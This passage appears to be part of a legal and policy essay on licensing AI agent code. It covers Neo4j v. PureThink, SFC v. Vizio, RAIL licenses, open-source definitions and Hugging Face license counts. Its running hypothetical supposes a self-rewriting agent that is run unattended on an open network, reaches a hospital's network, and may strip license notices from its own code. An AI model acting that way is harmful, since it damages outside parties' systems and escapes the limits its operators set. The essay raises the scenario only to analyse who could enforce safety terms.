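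After a trial without a jury, the district court awarded Neo4j $597,000 in July 2024, partly because it found that deleting the Commons Clause violated a federal law. That law prohibits removing "copyright management information", which includes the terms for using a work. The defendants appealed. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), the question on appeal is whether recipients may remove a restriction that the original licensor added. The appeal was still pending in February 2025, when Slashdot published *An Appeals Court May Kill a GNU GPL Software License*, and nobody seems to have reported a decision since.

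### Stripping a use restriction from a fork

If the ruling stands, the owner's use restriction still applies to the owner's code after someone deletes the restriction from a fork, and the deletion can be a separate violation. The law on copyright management information sets statutory damages at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Most courts do not require the owner to have registered the work first, so this law could help a developer who never registered an agent's code.

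It fits a self-rewriting agent less well, because it applies to people who intentionally remove the information and have reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. A lab whose agent deleted a license notice could argue that no person intended the removal. That argument would be weaker if someone at the lab noticed the missing text and published the agent anyway.

PureThink's argument would not work against a RAIL license, because RAIL licenses have no sentence that lets recipients remove restrictions, and their flow-down requirement obliges recipients to pass the restrictions on. A developer who attached a self-improvement clause to the AGPL could face the argument, because the AGPL contains the disputed sentence. Neo4j could add its restriction only because it owned the code, so even on the district court's reading, a developer whose scaffold contains other people's AGPL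 code could not add one.

The Commons Clause protects sales, unlike an ethical restriction. Neo4j was losing business to a former partner that advertised openly, so it had a motive to sue, a measurable loss and a known defendant. The author of a free AI agent loses no sales when a lab runs it on an open network. A court might uphold the author's clause just as readily, but the author has much less reason than Neo4j did to spend years in court.

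### The television buyer's lawsuit

The people a license protects may have the strongest reason to enforce it. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that supports free software, bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. The TV runs Linux and other programs licensed under version 2 of the GPL. A company that distributes such programs must supply their source code or a written offer to provide it. SFC found Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in October 2021. SFC explains in *Current Status of Vizio Case* that it wants the code and is not asking for money.

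SFC is suing as a customer and not as a copyright owner. California lets an outsider enforce a contract as an intended third-party beneficiary if the outsider passes three tests:

- The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
- Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the people who made the contract.
- Letting the outsider sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

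Vizio disputes only the last of these. In Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023), Judge Sandy Leal refused to dismiss the claim. She drew on an old New York case in which a man promised his wife to leave money to her niece, then broke the promise after the wife died. If only the wife's estate could sue, it would have no financial reason to do so, because it would pay for the lawsuit and the niece would get the money. Leal thought copyright holders were in much the same position, since they would bear the cost of enforcing the source-code rule "with no real benefit themselves". Vizio warned of tens of thousands of lawsuits if any customer could sue, and Leal answered that Vizio was responsible for its own compliance.

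SFC also asked Judge Leal to rule that Vizio owed it the code, and in March 2024 she declined. Vizio had produced statements from the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, that only copyright holders can enforce it. SFC's president had said something similar in 2012. Leal had excluded the foundation's web page as hearsay the previous December, but Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024) overruled SFC's objections and found that such statements left a factual dispute for trial. The foundation's director has since testified that third parties should be able to enforce the license, but the court found in a tentative ruling of December 2025 that this did not cancel out the earlier statements.

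SFC also makes a more ordinary argument, based on a TV menu that offered the source code on request. SFC says one of its employees asked for the code in a live chat with Vizio. The tentative ruling favored SFC on this point, but Baker Botts reports that in February 2026 the judge found factual disputes about who made the request and when, and sent both arguments to trial.

No jury has decided *SFC v. Vizio* yet. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that the case lost a trial date in January 2026 because an older case needed more time. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* then gave August 10 as the start date. The Software Freedom Conservancy lists the trial for "late 2026".

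Vizio won a narrower ruling in December 2025. In Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Leal held that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige Vizio to let people reinstall modified software on their TVs and still have the TVs work properly, because the drafters could easily have written such a duty and did not. According to Baker Botts, SFC replied that it had never claimed the TVs must keep working after a modification. For anyone drafting a safety clause, the reasoning matters more than the result, since it suggests that a judge will not add a right that the license leaves out.

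### Who could sue over an unsafe run

RAIL licenses do not specify who may enforce them. The OpenRAIL-M license that BigScience used requires distributors to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision by You" in their own agreements. Mitchell's *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* identifies two readings. If "by You" modifies "enforceable", the distributor can enforce the restrictions and perhaps nobody else can. If it modifies "included", the provision specifies only who must write the restrictions into the agreement. On either reading, the distributor must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them. The license also obliges distributors to "require" their users "to comply", which could mean anything from warning them to suing them.

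In Mitchell's example, somebody uses a model for harassment. The same chain can end in a self-improvement experiment. Suppose an independent developer publishes an agent under this wording and adds draft C, which permits unattended self-rewriting only on a machine whose connections are limited to a few named services. A company improves the agent and releases its own version with the restrictions intact. A lab downloads that version and lets it rewrite itself overnight with open internet access. The agent could reach a nearby hospital's poorly protected network.

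| Who wants to sue the lab | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer | Yes, over the original code that remains | Doubtful |
| The company | Yes, over what its programmers wrote | Yes |
| A contributor to the first version | Yes, if the contributor's own code remains | Doubtful |
| The hospital | No | Unsettled |

The first developer can sue the lab for infringement without a contract between them, provided a court treats draft C as a condition. A contract claim against the lab is doubtful because the lab accepted the company's terms and may never have seen the developer's. The GPL deals with this by having the original owner license every later recipient directly, and a RAIL could do the same. The developer could also sue the company for leaving out the restrictions, but probably not for failing to enforce them.

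The company is in the best legal position, since it has both an agreement with the lab and a copyright in its own additions. But it may not want to enforce either, because the lab could be a customer and a lawsuit would publicize that the company's product was used in a dangerous experiment.

A contributor who sent the first developer a bug fix normally keeps the copyright in it, unless the project requires contributors to sign it over. To enforce that copyright against the lab, the contributor has to prove that the lab copied those lines and that they are original enough to protect. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux programmer, sued the software company VMware in Germany and lost in 2016 because he had not shown precisely which of his code it had used. This would be even harder to prove if an agent had rewritten the file several times.

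The hospital owns no copyright, so it would have to claim as a third-party beneficiary. Leal's comparison with the niece helps it, because the developer would pay for the lawsuit and strangers would get the protection. The hospital would have more trouble showing that its claim fits the parties' reasonable expectations. The GPL at least mentions "any third party" who may ask for source code, and the duty to a person arises only after that person asks. A safety clause protects everyone whose computer the agent might reach. A lab could fairly say that it never expected to answer to all of them, and Vizio's warning about floods of lawsuits is more convincing here than it was for televisions.

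Copyright preemption would also be a problem for the hospital. SFC's contract claim survived because copyright law imposes no duty to hand over source code. Draft C regulates copying and modification, which helps the developer, but a court might therefore treat the hospital's claim as a copyright claim by someone who owns no copyright. A separate promise to isolate the machine would give the hospital a better claim, because copyright includes no right to have a computer disconnected.

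If the agent damaged the hospital's systems, the hospital could sue for negligence or under computer-misuse laws and would hardly need the license. A right to enforce the license would be most useful before any damage, but the hospital probably wouldn't know about the experiment then.

Mitchell proposes terms that would settle much of this. A stronger license would clearly bind users to the restrictions, and would require each developer in the chain to enforce them and to pass word of suspected violations back up the chain. Earlier contributors could enforce them indirectly, and the license would state that people whom the abuse affects can enforce them too. Some of these terms could accompany draft C:

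> **Illustrative draft D.** In any run that draft C applies to, you also promise to keep the agent on a machine that can connect only to the services named in Appendix 1. You make this promise for the benefit of anyone whose computers the agent could otherwise reach. Any such person, and any earlier licensor, may ask a court to order you to keep the promise, but may not claim money if you break it. If you learn that someone has broken these terms, you will tell whoever licensed the Software to you. This paragraph does not widen the permission in draft C.

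Ruling out money should discourage opportunistic lawsuits, though it also makes it harder to find a lawyer. Without the last sentence, a lab might argue that the new promise had replaced the condition.

Draft D leaves out Mitchell's duty to enforce. Nothing else in the chain gives the company a reason to act against its own customer, but the duty would also oblige a volunteer who published a small improvement to hire a lawyer whenever a stranger misused it, and many volunteers would choose other code instead. The duty to report is a much lighter burden. It might be the most useful of Mitchell's proposals for self-improvement, because the company that supports the lab's software is more likely than the original developer to hear about the experiment.

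### Finding an anonymous user

Mitchell observes that a credible legal threat deters people, at least those who can be found and held to account. Everyone in the chain above was identifiable. A licensor has two main ways to find out who is behind an anonymous account that has broken the license.

A Doe suit names a placeholder as the defendant. Plaintiffs in California often list placeholders alongside named defendants in case they discover more wrongdoers later, and the caption on a brief by Vizio (2025) lists "DOES 1 through 50" beside the company. A plaintiff who has no real name can ask the court for permission to subpoena a website or internet provider before the case properly begins. Federal courts in California commonly apply four tests from a 1999 case about the domain name seescandy.com. The plaintiff must identify the defendant specifically enough to show that it is a real person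 or company that can be sued in that court. The plaintiff must also describe earlier efforts to find the defendant, show that the claim could survive a motion to dismiss, and explain why the subpoena is likely to produce a name.

Film companies use this procedure in bulk against people who share movies online. File-sharing networks reveal each participant's internet address, so a company can record an address and the time, then ask the provider which customer had that address. That customer may not be the person who shared the movie. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim against a man who ran an adult care home, because paying for an internet connection that several people could use did not show that he was the infringer.

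The other method is a subpoena under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires no lawsuit. The copyright owner gives a federal court clerk a copy of a takedown notice that identifies the infringing material, a proposed subpoena, and a sworn statement that the owner will use the alleged infringer's identity only to protect the copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena, and the hosting company must disclose what it knows about that person's identity. In March 2023, Twitter used one to demand that GitHub identify the holder of an account that had posted parts of Twitter's source code.

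This kind of subpoena would suit a licensor who found a fork of an agent on GitHub with the use restrictions missing. The licensor can give the fork's URL in the notice, and GitHub has an account record and probably some login history. If the poster signed up with a throwaway email address and hid their location, though, the subpoena would reveal little about them. A judge can also quash the subpoena, as a federal judge in San Francisco did in 2022 to protect an anonymous Twitter user who had posted photographs while criticizing a financier, partly because the posts looked like fair use.

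The licensor cannot begin either method when somebody downloads an agent and runs it in private. Nobody has posted anything, so the licensor cannot send a takedown notice. GitHub may have some record of downloads, but the license invites people to download the agent, so almost everyone on a list of several thousand downloaders would have done nothing wrong. A court would be unlikely to order GitHub to disclose that list on the chance that one of them had broken the terms. A Doe complaint would fail at the start because "whoever may have run my agent on an open network" does not identify a real person.

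The language model's provider may well have logs of the agent's requests, and a cloud company may well have a record of who rented the machine. The licensor can't subpoena these records without knowing which company to ask about and roughly when the run took place. If a lab uses its own machine and an open-weight model, nobody else will have such records. The licensor would need a lead from outside the legal process, such as a former employee, a published result, or unexplained traffic on somebody else's server.

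## The Open Source Definition and the rejection of use restrictions

A licensor may never find the people who break a use restriction, and many people who check a license before using the code reject such restrictions on principle. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintain the definitions that most programmers use to decide whether a license is free or open source. Both definitions exclude licenses that limit what people may do with a program.

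### The two definitions

The FSF's definition, the older of the two, lists four freedoms, numbered 0 to 3. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. The others cover studying and changing the program, sharing copies, and sharing modified versions. A license must grant all four, so one that bans use for surveillance is nonfree even if it grants the other three.

OSI's list has ten criteria. They derive from guidelines that the Debian project uses to decide which programs belong in its version of Linux, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Two of them conflict directly with RAIL:

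- *Criterion 5.* A license must not "discriminate against any person or group of persons".
- *Criterion 6.* A license must not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor".

OSI gives business and genetic research as examples of fields, and says it mainly wanted to prevent licenses that exclude commercial users. A research-only RAIL is such a license. The standard RAIL bans on predicting crimes or setting insurance premiums serve a different purpose, but they also prohibit use in particular fields.

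A clause on self-improvement is a less obvious case. Draft C permits unattended self-rewriting on an isolated machine, so its author could argue that it regulates how people work in a field without barring work in it. The license would probably still fail criterion 3, which requires a license to allow modifications, because draft C withholds permission to modify in some runs. The developer therefore has to choose between meeting the definition and tying the clause to modification, which gives it the best chance in a copyright case. Requiring users to click to accept the terms would help to prove a contract, but OSI aimed criterion 10 specifically at licenses that require such a click.

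An open-source license cannot impose a restriction even if it copies existing law. OSI's note on criterion 5 uses the example of export controls, which limit where people may send certain software. A license may warn users about these controls and remind them to obey the law, but "it may not incorporate such restrictions itself". If Congress banned unsafe self-improvement runs, an open-source agent's license could mention the ban but could not make permission depend on obeying it. This makes some sense because a license term would outlive the law's repeal and would apply in countries that never passed it.

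Legislators may want such terms anyway. As first enacted, California's AI Transparency Act required large providers of generative AI to revoke a license when they learned that the licensee had disabled the system's ability to label its output. In 2026 GitHub joined other AI companies in opposing updates to the act, and argued that the duty to revoke licenses conflicts with the principles of free and open-source licensing. Kühn (2026) calls that claim mistaken in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. A law that required safety terms in the licenses of self-improving agents would probably start the same dispute.

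OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, because a trained model isn't source code and the older Open Source Definition did not specify what a model's developer had to release. The new definition requires the code, the model's parameters and detailed information about the training data. It also requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, so a model under an OpenRAIL license, which restricts use, does not qualify even if its developer publishes all the code and training data. An agent scaffold is ordinary source code, so the older definition covers it.

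### The case against RAIL and the reply

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing and compliance manager published a statement on RAIL. The summary in *FSF blogs* calls any license that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". The fuller text, which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length, has two main arguments.

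The first argument is that RAIL doesn't require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, namely the training data, training settings, trained model and source code. A company could forbid a list of bad uses, keep all of this material secret, and still market its product as responsible. This is true, but it is equally true of the MIT license, which the FSF accepts as free even though it doesn't require anyone to publish source code. The argument shows that a RAIL is not enough to make AI ethical, but not that a use restriction makes it worse.

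The second argument is that a restriction keeps people from using a program for the common good. The FSF would instead fight injustice through public support for free tools, strong copyleft licenses, and organizations that hold copyrights and can afford to enforce them. It had also argued in January 2025, in a text that appears in Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, that licenses forbidding harmful practices would not achieve their goal. Richard Stallman, who founded the FSF, has argued that a state that wants to torture people will ignore a license that forbids it, and that licenses depend on the state for enforcement.

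In a 2023 post, the licensing lawyer Kate Downing criticized RAIL on practical grounds. Downing thought the restrictions were so vague that a court would probably refuse to enforce some of them, and raised the possibility of copyright misuse. Downing then set both problems aside and outlined two ways to restructure the licenses so that someone in the chain could enforce them.

Mitchell agreed that the enforcement terms had gaps but disagreed that vagueness would cancel the restrictions. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) points out that courts strike down vague criminal laws because the state imposes those laws on everyone. People choose their contracts, and contract law has no such rule. A court can void a whole contract if a term is so unclear and so important that the parties may never have reached a deal, but this rarely happens. Otherwise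 the court picks a meaning using dictionaries, evidence of context and rules of interpretation.

Neither rule lets a user of a self-improving agent simply ignore an unclear restriction. Suppose the university group argued that "isolated" in draft A is too vague to enforce. If it won completely, the license would be void and the group would have had no permission to copy the agent. It would do better to ask for a favorable reading. When other methods of interpretation fail, courts read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. The group might therefore persuade a judge that a change "takes effect" only when it leaves the test machine, which would narrow the clause but leave it in force.

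Mitchell also observes that large firms comply with RAIL terms, avoid the code, or ask for a waiver. If their lawyers thought the terms void, these firms would presumably ignore them openly. Mitchell says broad terms have "splash damage" because cautious users avoid even uses that the terms might not prohibit. Broad terms are therefore useful to a licensor who wants big companies to be careful, but they also drive away companies that would never have done anything dangerous.

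The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licenses fail criterion 6 but still calls OpenRAIL "open". It argues that a license can balance a copyright grant about as broad as Apache 2.0's against a list of forbidden uses. It adds that its main aim "is not to evangelize what is open and what is not". The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, which favors new kinds of license for machine learning, notes that artists have long been able to choose a Creative Commons license that bars commercial use, an option with no counterpart in open-source software.

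Legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also call the open-or-closed question a "dangerous oversimplification" that AI policy inherited from open-source software. If openness has degrees, an agent under an OpenRAIL license is much closer to an MIT-licensed agent than to a commercial product that nobody can inspect. That description seems right, but it won't help a developer whose code is subject to a rule based only on whether the license meets the Open Source Definition.

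The Open Source Initiative (OSI) included a panel on RAIL licenses in its 2023 webinar series, with Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor of the RAIL Initiative, Jenny Lee, and Luis Villa, an open-source licensing lawyer. According to the summary in OSI's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the discussion traced RAIL to worries about AI released without ethical safeguards, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal as one inspiration. Some argued against diluting the term "open source" and proposed calling restricted models something else, such as "responsible source". The discussion also included calls for standard terms and better compliance tools. A new name would prevent confusion about what a license allows, and the RAIL Initiative could accept it without giving up much, since it already avoids the open-source label. OSI's 2024 definition did not allow use restrictions.

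### When the harm falls on outsiders

Freedom 0 makes sense for people who run software on their own computers for their own ends, but a self-improvement run can harm people who don't use the software at all. If a lab's agent gets into a hospital's network, the freedom to run that agent for any purpose does not benefit the hospital, which never used it. The FSF argues that more free software gives users "real choices", but the hospital was not a user and had no choice to make. A commenter on the Slashdot story raised a similar objection about governments, which can use AI to invade privacy irreversibly.

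The FSF already accepts that a license may protect people who have no copy of the program. Under its Affero GPL, anyone who modifies a program and lets others use it over a network must offer those users the source code. Like draft C, this is a condition on modification that benefits outsiders. The FSF could reply that these outsiders are at least users, and that the operator may still do anything at all with the program. Both points are fair, but the disagreement is then about which outsiders deserve protection and from what, and a hospital has a stronger claim to be left alone than a website's visitors have to its source code. Mitchell made a broader version of this point about the lawyer Heather Meeker's objections to ethical licenses in *Heather Meeker on “Ethos Licensing”* (2019), subtitled "free and open is ethos licensing, too".

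The open-source side has a stronger argument about who gains power from the restriction. A license doesn't bind the owner of the code. A company that published its agent under draft C could let the agent rewrite itself on an open network while forbidding everyone else to do so, including safety researchers who wanted to reproduce a failure. The license would not make the hospital any safer from the company. A statute would bind both the company and anyone who wrote a scaffold from scratch. In its note on export controls, OSI likewise leaves the limits to the law and keeps them out of the license.

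The FSF's word "unethical" therefore seems too strong for restrictions on self-improvement. Asking people to isolate a hazardous experiment burdens them very little and may prevent serious harm to others. The objection that such a license won't achieve its goal is harder to answer, and supporters partly accept it. An article in The Conversation supporting OpenRAIL admits that licenses work only as well as they are enforced.

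### "Good, not Evil" at the Apache Software Foundation

The JSON License, which has a one-line ban on using the software for evil, shows the practical problems that exclusion causes. Douglas Crockford, who specified the JSON format, long refused to remove the line, according to TLDRLegal's *The JSON License*.

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, at first let those projects include JSON-licensed code. According to Black Duck, a company that scans code for license problems, Apache reasoned that the sentence was "clearly a joke". Apache later worried that lawyers at companies using its software might take the sentence seriously. On November 3, 2016, it moved the license to Category X, the list of licenses barred from its projects.

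Gates (2016), in *A grace period for getting rid of JSON license jars*, wrote on November 16 that the decision had blocked all releases of Hadoop, Hive and Spark, three widely used programs for processing large amounts of data, until their developers dealt with the problem. The Hive team had a maintenance release waiting. Many projects were affected because they relied on a shared Hadoop component that used the JSON library. The options developers discussed included a compatible replacement, which required little new code but covered less of the original's behavior. They also discussed switching to a different library such as Jackson, which meant rewriting code but looked best in the long run.

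A week later, Apache gave projects that had already released software with the library until the end of April 2017 to replace it. Jagielski (2016), in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, acknowledged that there had been no real outcry from users over the license. The problem was that OSI had not approved it. Apache removed the code because of a rule and a concern about lawyers, and did not require evidence that the clause had ever caught anyone using the software for evil or harmed an honest user.

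Linux distributions objected too. PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, included a JSON parser under the same license. Some distributions replaced it, and PHP adopted a newly written parser for version 7 in 2015, with the license as one of the stated reasons. Trac, a project management program, had replaced its JSON parser in less than two months in 2012. By Crockford's account, IBM instead repeatedly asked for waivers. A waiver is simple when one person owns the code, but a project with fifty contributors who each kept their copyright might need all of them to sign.

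Draft C fails the first two criteria in the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF 3rd Party License Policy*, no matter how carefully somebody words it. The first is that a license must meet the Open Source Definition, and the second is that it must not impose significant restrictions beyond those of Apache 2.0. On its license page, in a passage that Black Duck quotes, Apache also objects to "subjective Field of use restrictions" that name nobody to decide what counts as evil. Draft C is much less subjective than that joke, because a judge can find out whether a machine had an open internet connection.

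### GPL-2.0 and a RAIL on the same program

ccBitTorrent, a file-sharing program, tries to have both kinds of license. In ordinary dual licensing, the user picks one of two licenses and ignores the other. ccBitTorrent's *License* instead applies version 2 of the GPL and the ccBT RAIL "simultaneously", and requires users to comply with all the terms of both. The same page explains that the GPL lets people use the software for any purpose and distribute modified versions. The RAIL forbids a list of purposes, and a note in ccBT's text warns that a license of this type does not necessarily permit modifications.

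The contradiction becomes a legal problem when someone wants to share the program. Version 2 of the GPL allows a person to pass on copies, modified or not, but forbids them to impose "any further restrictions" on the next recipient's use of the rights it grants. A RAIL's flow-down requirement obliges the same person to impose such restrictions, so they cannot share the program without breaking one of the licenses. Under the GPL, someone who cannot satisfy both its terms and their other obligations may not distribute the program at all.

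So a program released under both the GPL and a RAIL gives its recipients less freedom than either license would alone. They can run it for purposes the RAIL allows, but they cannot safely share it. A recipient might argue that the GPL must override the RAIL, because the developer advertised the GPL's freedoms and courts read unclear terms against the drafter. Version 3 of the GPL makes that argument easier because it contains the sentence PureThink relied on, which lets recipients remove further restrictions. Version 2 has no such sentence.

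ccBitTorrent's developers have not broken the GPL by attaching a RAIL if, like Neo4j, they own all the code. They are not allowed to attach one if the program includes someone else's GPL code.

The FSF and its allies have been dealing with similar mixtures elsewhere. In April 2026 the FSF published a post titled "You cannot use the GNU (A)GPL to take software freedom away". The Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) concerns software that people may redistribute only with advertising that nobody may remove. Neither dispute is about safety, but both organizations would see draft C on top of the Affero GPL as another "further restriction".

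The incompatibility also works in the other direction. Suppose a team maintains a coding tool under the GPL and wants to build in the planning module of an agent released under draft C. The team would have to release the combined program under the GPL with no added restrictions, which draft C does not allow. It can leave the module out, persuade the module's owner to relicense it, or write another. Two safety-minded developers would face the same problem in combining their code if each wrote their own clause and the requirements differed. Standard wording, which the RAIL Initiative recommends, would prevent conflicts between developers' clauses but not the conflict with the GPL.

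### What would happen to a restricted agent framework

Suppose a developer releases a good agent framework, a reusable scaffold on which other people build their agents, under an OpenRAIL-S license with draft C added. The likely sequence is that foundations refuse it, Linux distributions leave it out, company lawyers flag it, and programmers who want to avoid the trouble build on something else. The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

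| Step | Evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations refuse the framework | Apache's written policy, and its removal of JSON-licensed code | Almost nothing for Apache; other foundations may differ |
| Distributions leave it out | Debian's guidelines, and the replacement of PHP's parser | Whether this matters for code that people download from GitHub |
| Companies avoid it | Mitchell's observations and the JSON waivers | How many companies would refuse, and how firmly |
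| Developers choose a substitute | Apache, PHP and Trac all replaced JSON-licensed code | Whether agent developers would do the same |

The second step probably matters least. A distribution's refusal hurts a basic library that thousands of other programs need, but people who experiment with agents mostly get their code directly from the project's repository. Apache's rule binds only Apache's projects. A framework could be excluded by both and still be popular among researchers.

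Company policy matters more, and the evidence on it is mixed. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, warns that RAIL licenses lack OSI approval and create legal complications for businesses that build on the models. It also suggests that some of these models are too popular to avoid, so lawyers will have to learn the license. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) estimate that by the end of 2023, roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licenses with use restrictions, even though such licenses don't meet the Open Source Definition.

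Most of the famous examples are models, though, and a model is much harder to replace than a scaffold. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so a company that wants a particular one will put up with its terms. A scaffold can be a few files of code whose method is already public. It is more like the JSON library, which was useful but ordinary, and other people had written equivalents. Even for models, unrestricted terms are gaining support. WeAreDevelopers describes a talk that presents OpenMDW, a permissive license written for machine-learning models, as an alternative to OpenRAIL.

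The RAIL Initiative advises developers that switching a widely used work from a permissive license to an OpenRAIL "might deter some users", who may keep using an old version or, if the work is source code, fork it. No one appears to have measured how often this happens. A study could compare agent frameworks of similar quality under different licenses, or follow one framework before and after a license change, but few agent frameworks have ever carried a RAIL.

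If substitution did happen, the clause would be counterproductive in one respect. The companies most likely to leave are those whose lawyers read licenses, and they are also the ones most likely to have obeyed draft C. Their engineers would contribute bug fixes and improvements to the unrestricted framework, while the restricted one kept the users who accept its terms and those who never read them. If the restricted framework came with a well-built isolated environment, the clause would have moved careful people away from the safer tool.

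A developer can avoid this by putting the safeguard in the code instead of the license. The framework could ship under Apache 2.0 with isolation switched on by default and a warning in the README, since the Open Source Definition permits warnings. The definition's fourth criterion also lets a license require modified versions to carry a different name. A developer could require this but separately grant trademark permission to forks that keep the isolation, so they can use the original name. Users could then recognize those forks by name, and Apache's lawyers would have much less to object to. Anyone who wanted to run the agent on an open network could still lawfully change the setting in about a minute.

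## Stable Diffusion and Hugging Face: use restrictions among anonymous users

Models with use restrictions can still attract many users. In 2022, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion came out under licenses much like the one a cautious agent developer might choose. BLOOM is a language model whose license the RAIL Initiative helped write. Stable Diffusion turns written descriptions into images and runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. Both are on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and a huge number of people have downloaded Stable Diffusion and models derived from it. Most of these people are anonymous, and nobody monitors how they use the models.

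### The terms on BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

The BLOOM license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), lists 13 forbidden uses. Nobody may use the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread falsehoods to hurt people, harass others, give medical advice or predict crimes. Other clauses cover discrimination, impersonation, personal information and automated decisions about legal rights.

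Stable Diffusion's developers adapted this text three months later. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) keeps eleven of the thirteen bans, dropping those on impersonating people and on publishing machine-generated text without disclosing that it is machine-generated. Dropping the impersonation ban was an odd choice for an image generator, since fake pictures of real people were an obvious risk. The remaining bans on harassment and harmful falsehoods cover only some of those pictures.

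Both licenses have the same flow-down requirement, which also applies to companies that offer the model, or one derived from it, as an online service. They define derived models broadly, including fine-tuned versions and even new models trained on the original's output to perform similarly. An agent license with a similar definition could cover some successors that contain none of the original code, though it could probably be enforced against them only as a contract.

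Stable Diffusion's license, like BLOOM's, restricts the model but not the source code. A developer who put OpenRAIL-M on an agent scaffold without editing the definitions would therefore leave the scaffold unrestricted.

Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to change its output. The license for a later version of Stable Diffusion, which appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022), keeps only the first of these rights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can exercise that right by closing a user's account. But a downloaded model works without an internet connection, and neither license requires users to install anything that would let the licensor reach it. The licensor therefore has no means of exercising the right against most users of Stable Diffusion.

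### How far the licenses spread

McDuff and colleagues, who sorted license clauses in their 2024 study, also counted licenses on Hugging Face. In January 2024 the site had 174,163 models with a license, and 41,700 of them, or 24.0 percent, used a RAIL, up from 209 models sixteen months earlier. Only the Apache license was more common.

Two counts from 2025 are harder to compare with these because they use broader categories than the 2024 study did. One is in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the other is in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

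| Date | Models | Share of licensed models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | RAIL |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | RAIL |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | RAIL |
| April 2025 | 114,797 | 19.0% | Licenses written for machine learning |
| 2025 | Roughly 78,000 | 12.1% | All licenses with use restrictions |

The last two rows differ by more than 35,000 models, so the two teams must have sorted licenses differently. On either count, the number of restricted models rose after January 2024 while their share fell. The most recent survey, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), is consistent with this trend. RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and ranked OpenRAIL third, behind Apache and MIT. Almost 70 percent of the models had no license.

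These counts overstate how many people chose a use restriction. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and uploads the result has to keep its restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model under such licenses in January 2024. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads that month, behind Creative Commons as well. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, found that restrictive licenses tend to give way to permissive or copyleft ones over successive generations of fine-tuning.

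### What the licensors wanted, and what they can see

McDuff and colleagues also held half-hour interviews with four AI researchers and developers who had each released a project under a responsible AI license in the previous two years. They wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and felt that ordinary open-source licenses did not address this. An entrepreneur said licensing was "not our expertise". A roboticist wanted a term against destroying people or property, which other licenses lacked. The interviews explain why a developer adopts such a license, but they can't show whether it changes what users do, because the team spoke only to licensors.

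In the 2025 study of the RAIL Initiative's license generator, research-only licenses were the most popular type. Among the optional clauses, users least often picked those restricting activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone. If so, developers restrict the harms they can easily picture, and few would think to restrict self-improvement unless the license generator listed it as an option.

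Code scanning may miss forbidden uses, so the team hopes that fingerprints, which identify a model, and watermarks, which identify its output, will help. Either could help show that an image came from Stable Diffusion, but a licensor would still have to find out who made it. The team also suggests a public forum where people could report violations. That might work against a company that misuses a model openly, since customers or employees would notice.

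### The license-drift audit

Jewitt and colleagues studied a narrower question that outsiders can answer, which is whether a model's license terms reach the applications people build with it. The audit had four steps:

1. The team collected the license tags of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025.
2. It picked the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that mention them.
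3. It analyzed the code to confirm that each program really runs the model and doesn't just name it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories, which used 6,999 models.
4. It scanned the license and notice files in each repository and compared the result with the model's license.

The comparison covered 362,424 links between a model and a repository. The team's software found a license conflict in 128,568 of them (35.5 percent), usually because the model had a restrictive license and the repository had replaced it with a permissive one. Licenses written for machine learning were kept least often. Only 0.4 percent of the repositories that used a model under such a license kept a license of that kind.

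Jewitt and colleagues call this "systemic non-compliance", but the figure depends heavily on the legal judgment that a machine-learning license can conflict with a permissive one. Such pairings account for 109,214 of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5 percent. The team also applied two older sets of compatibility rules, neither designed for use restrictions, to the same links and found conflict rates of 3.2 and 1.1 percent.

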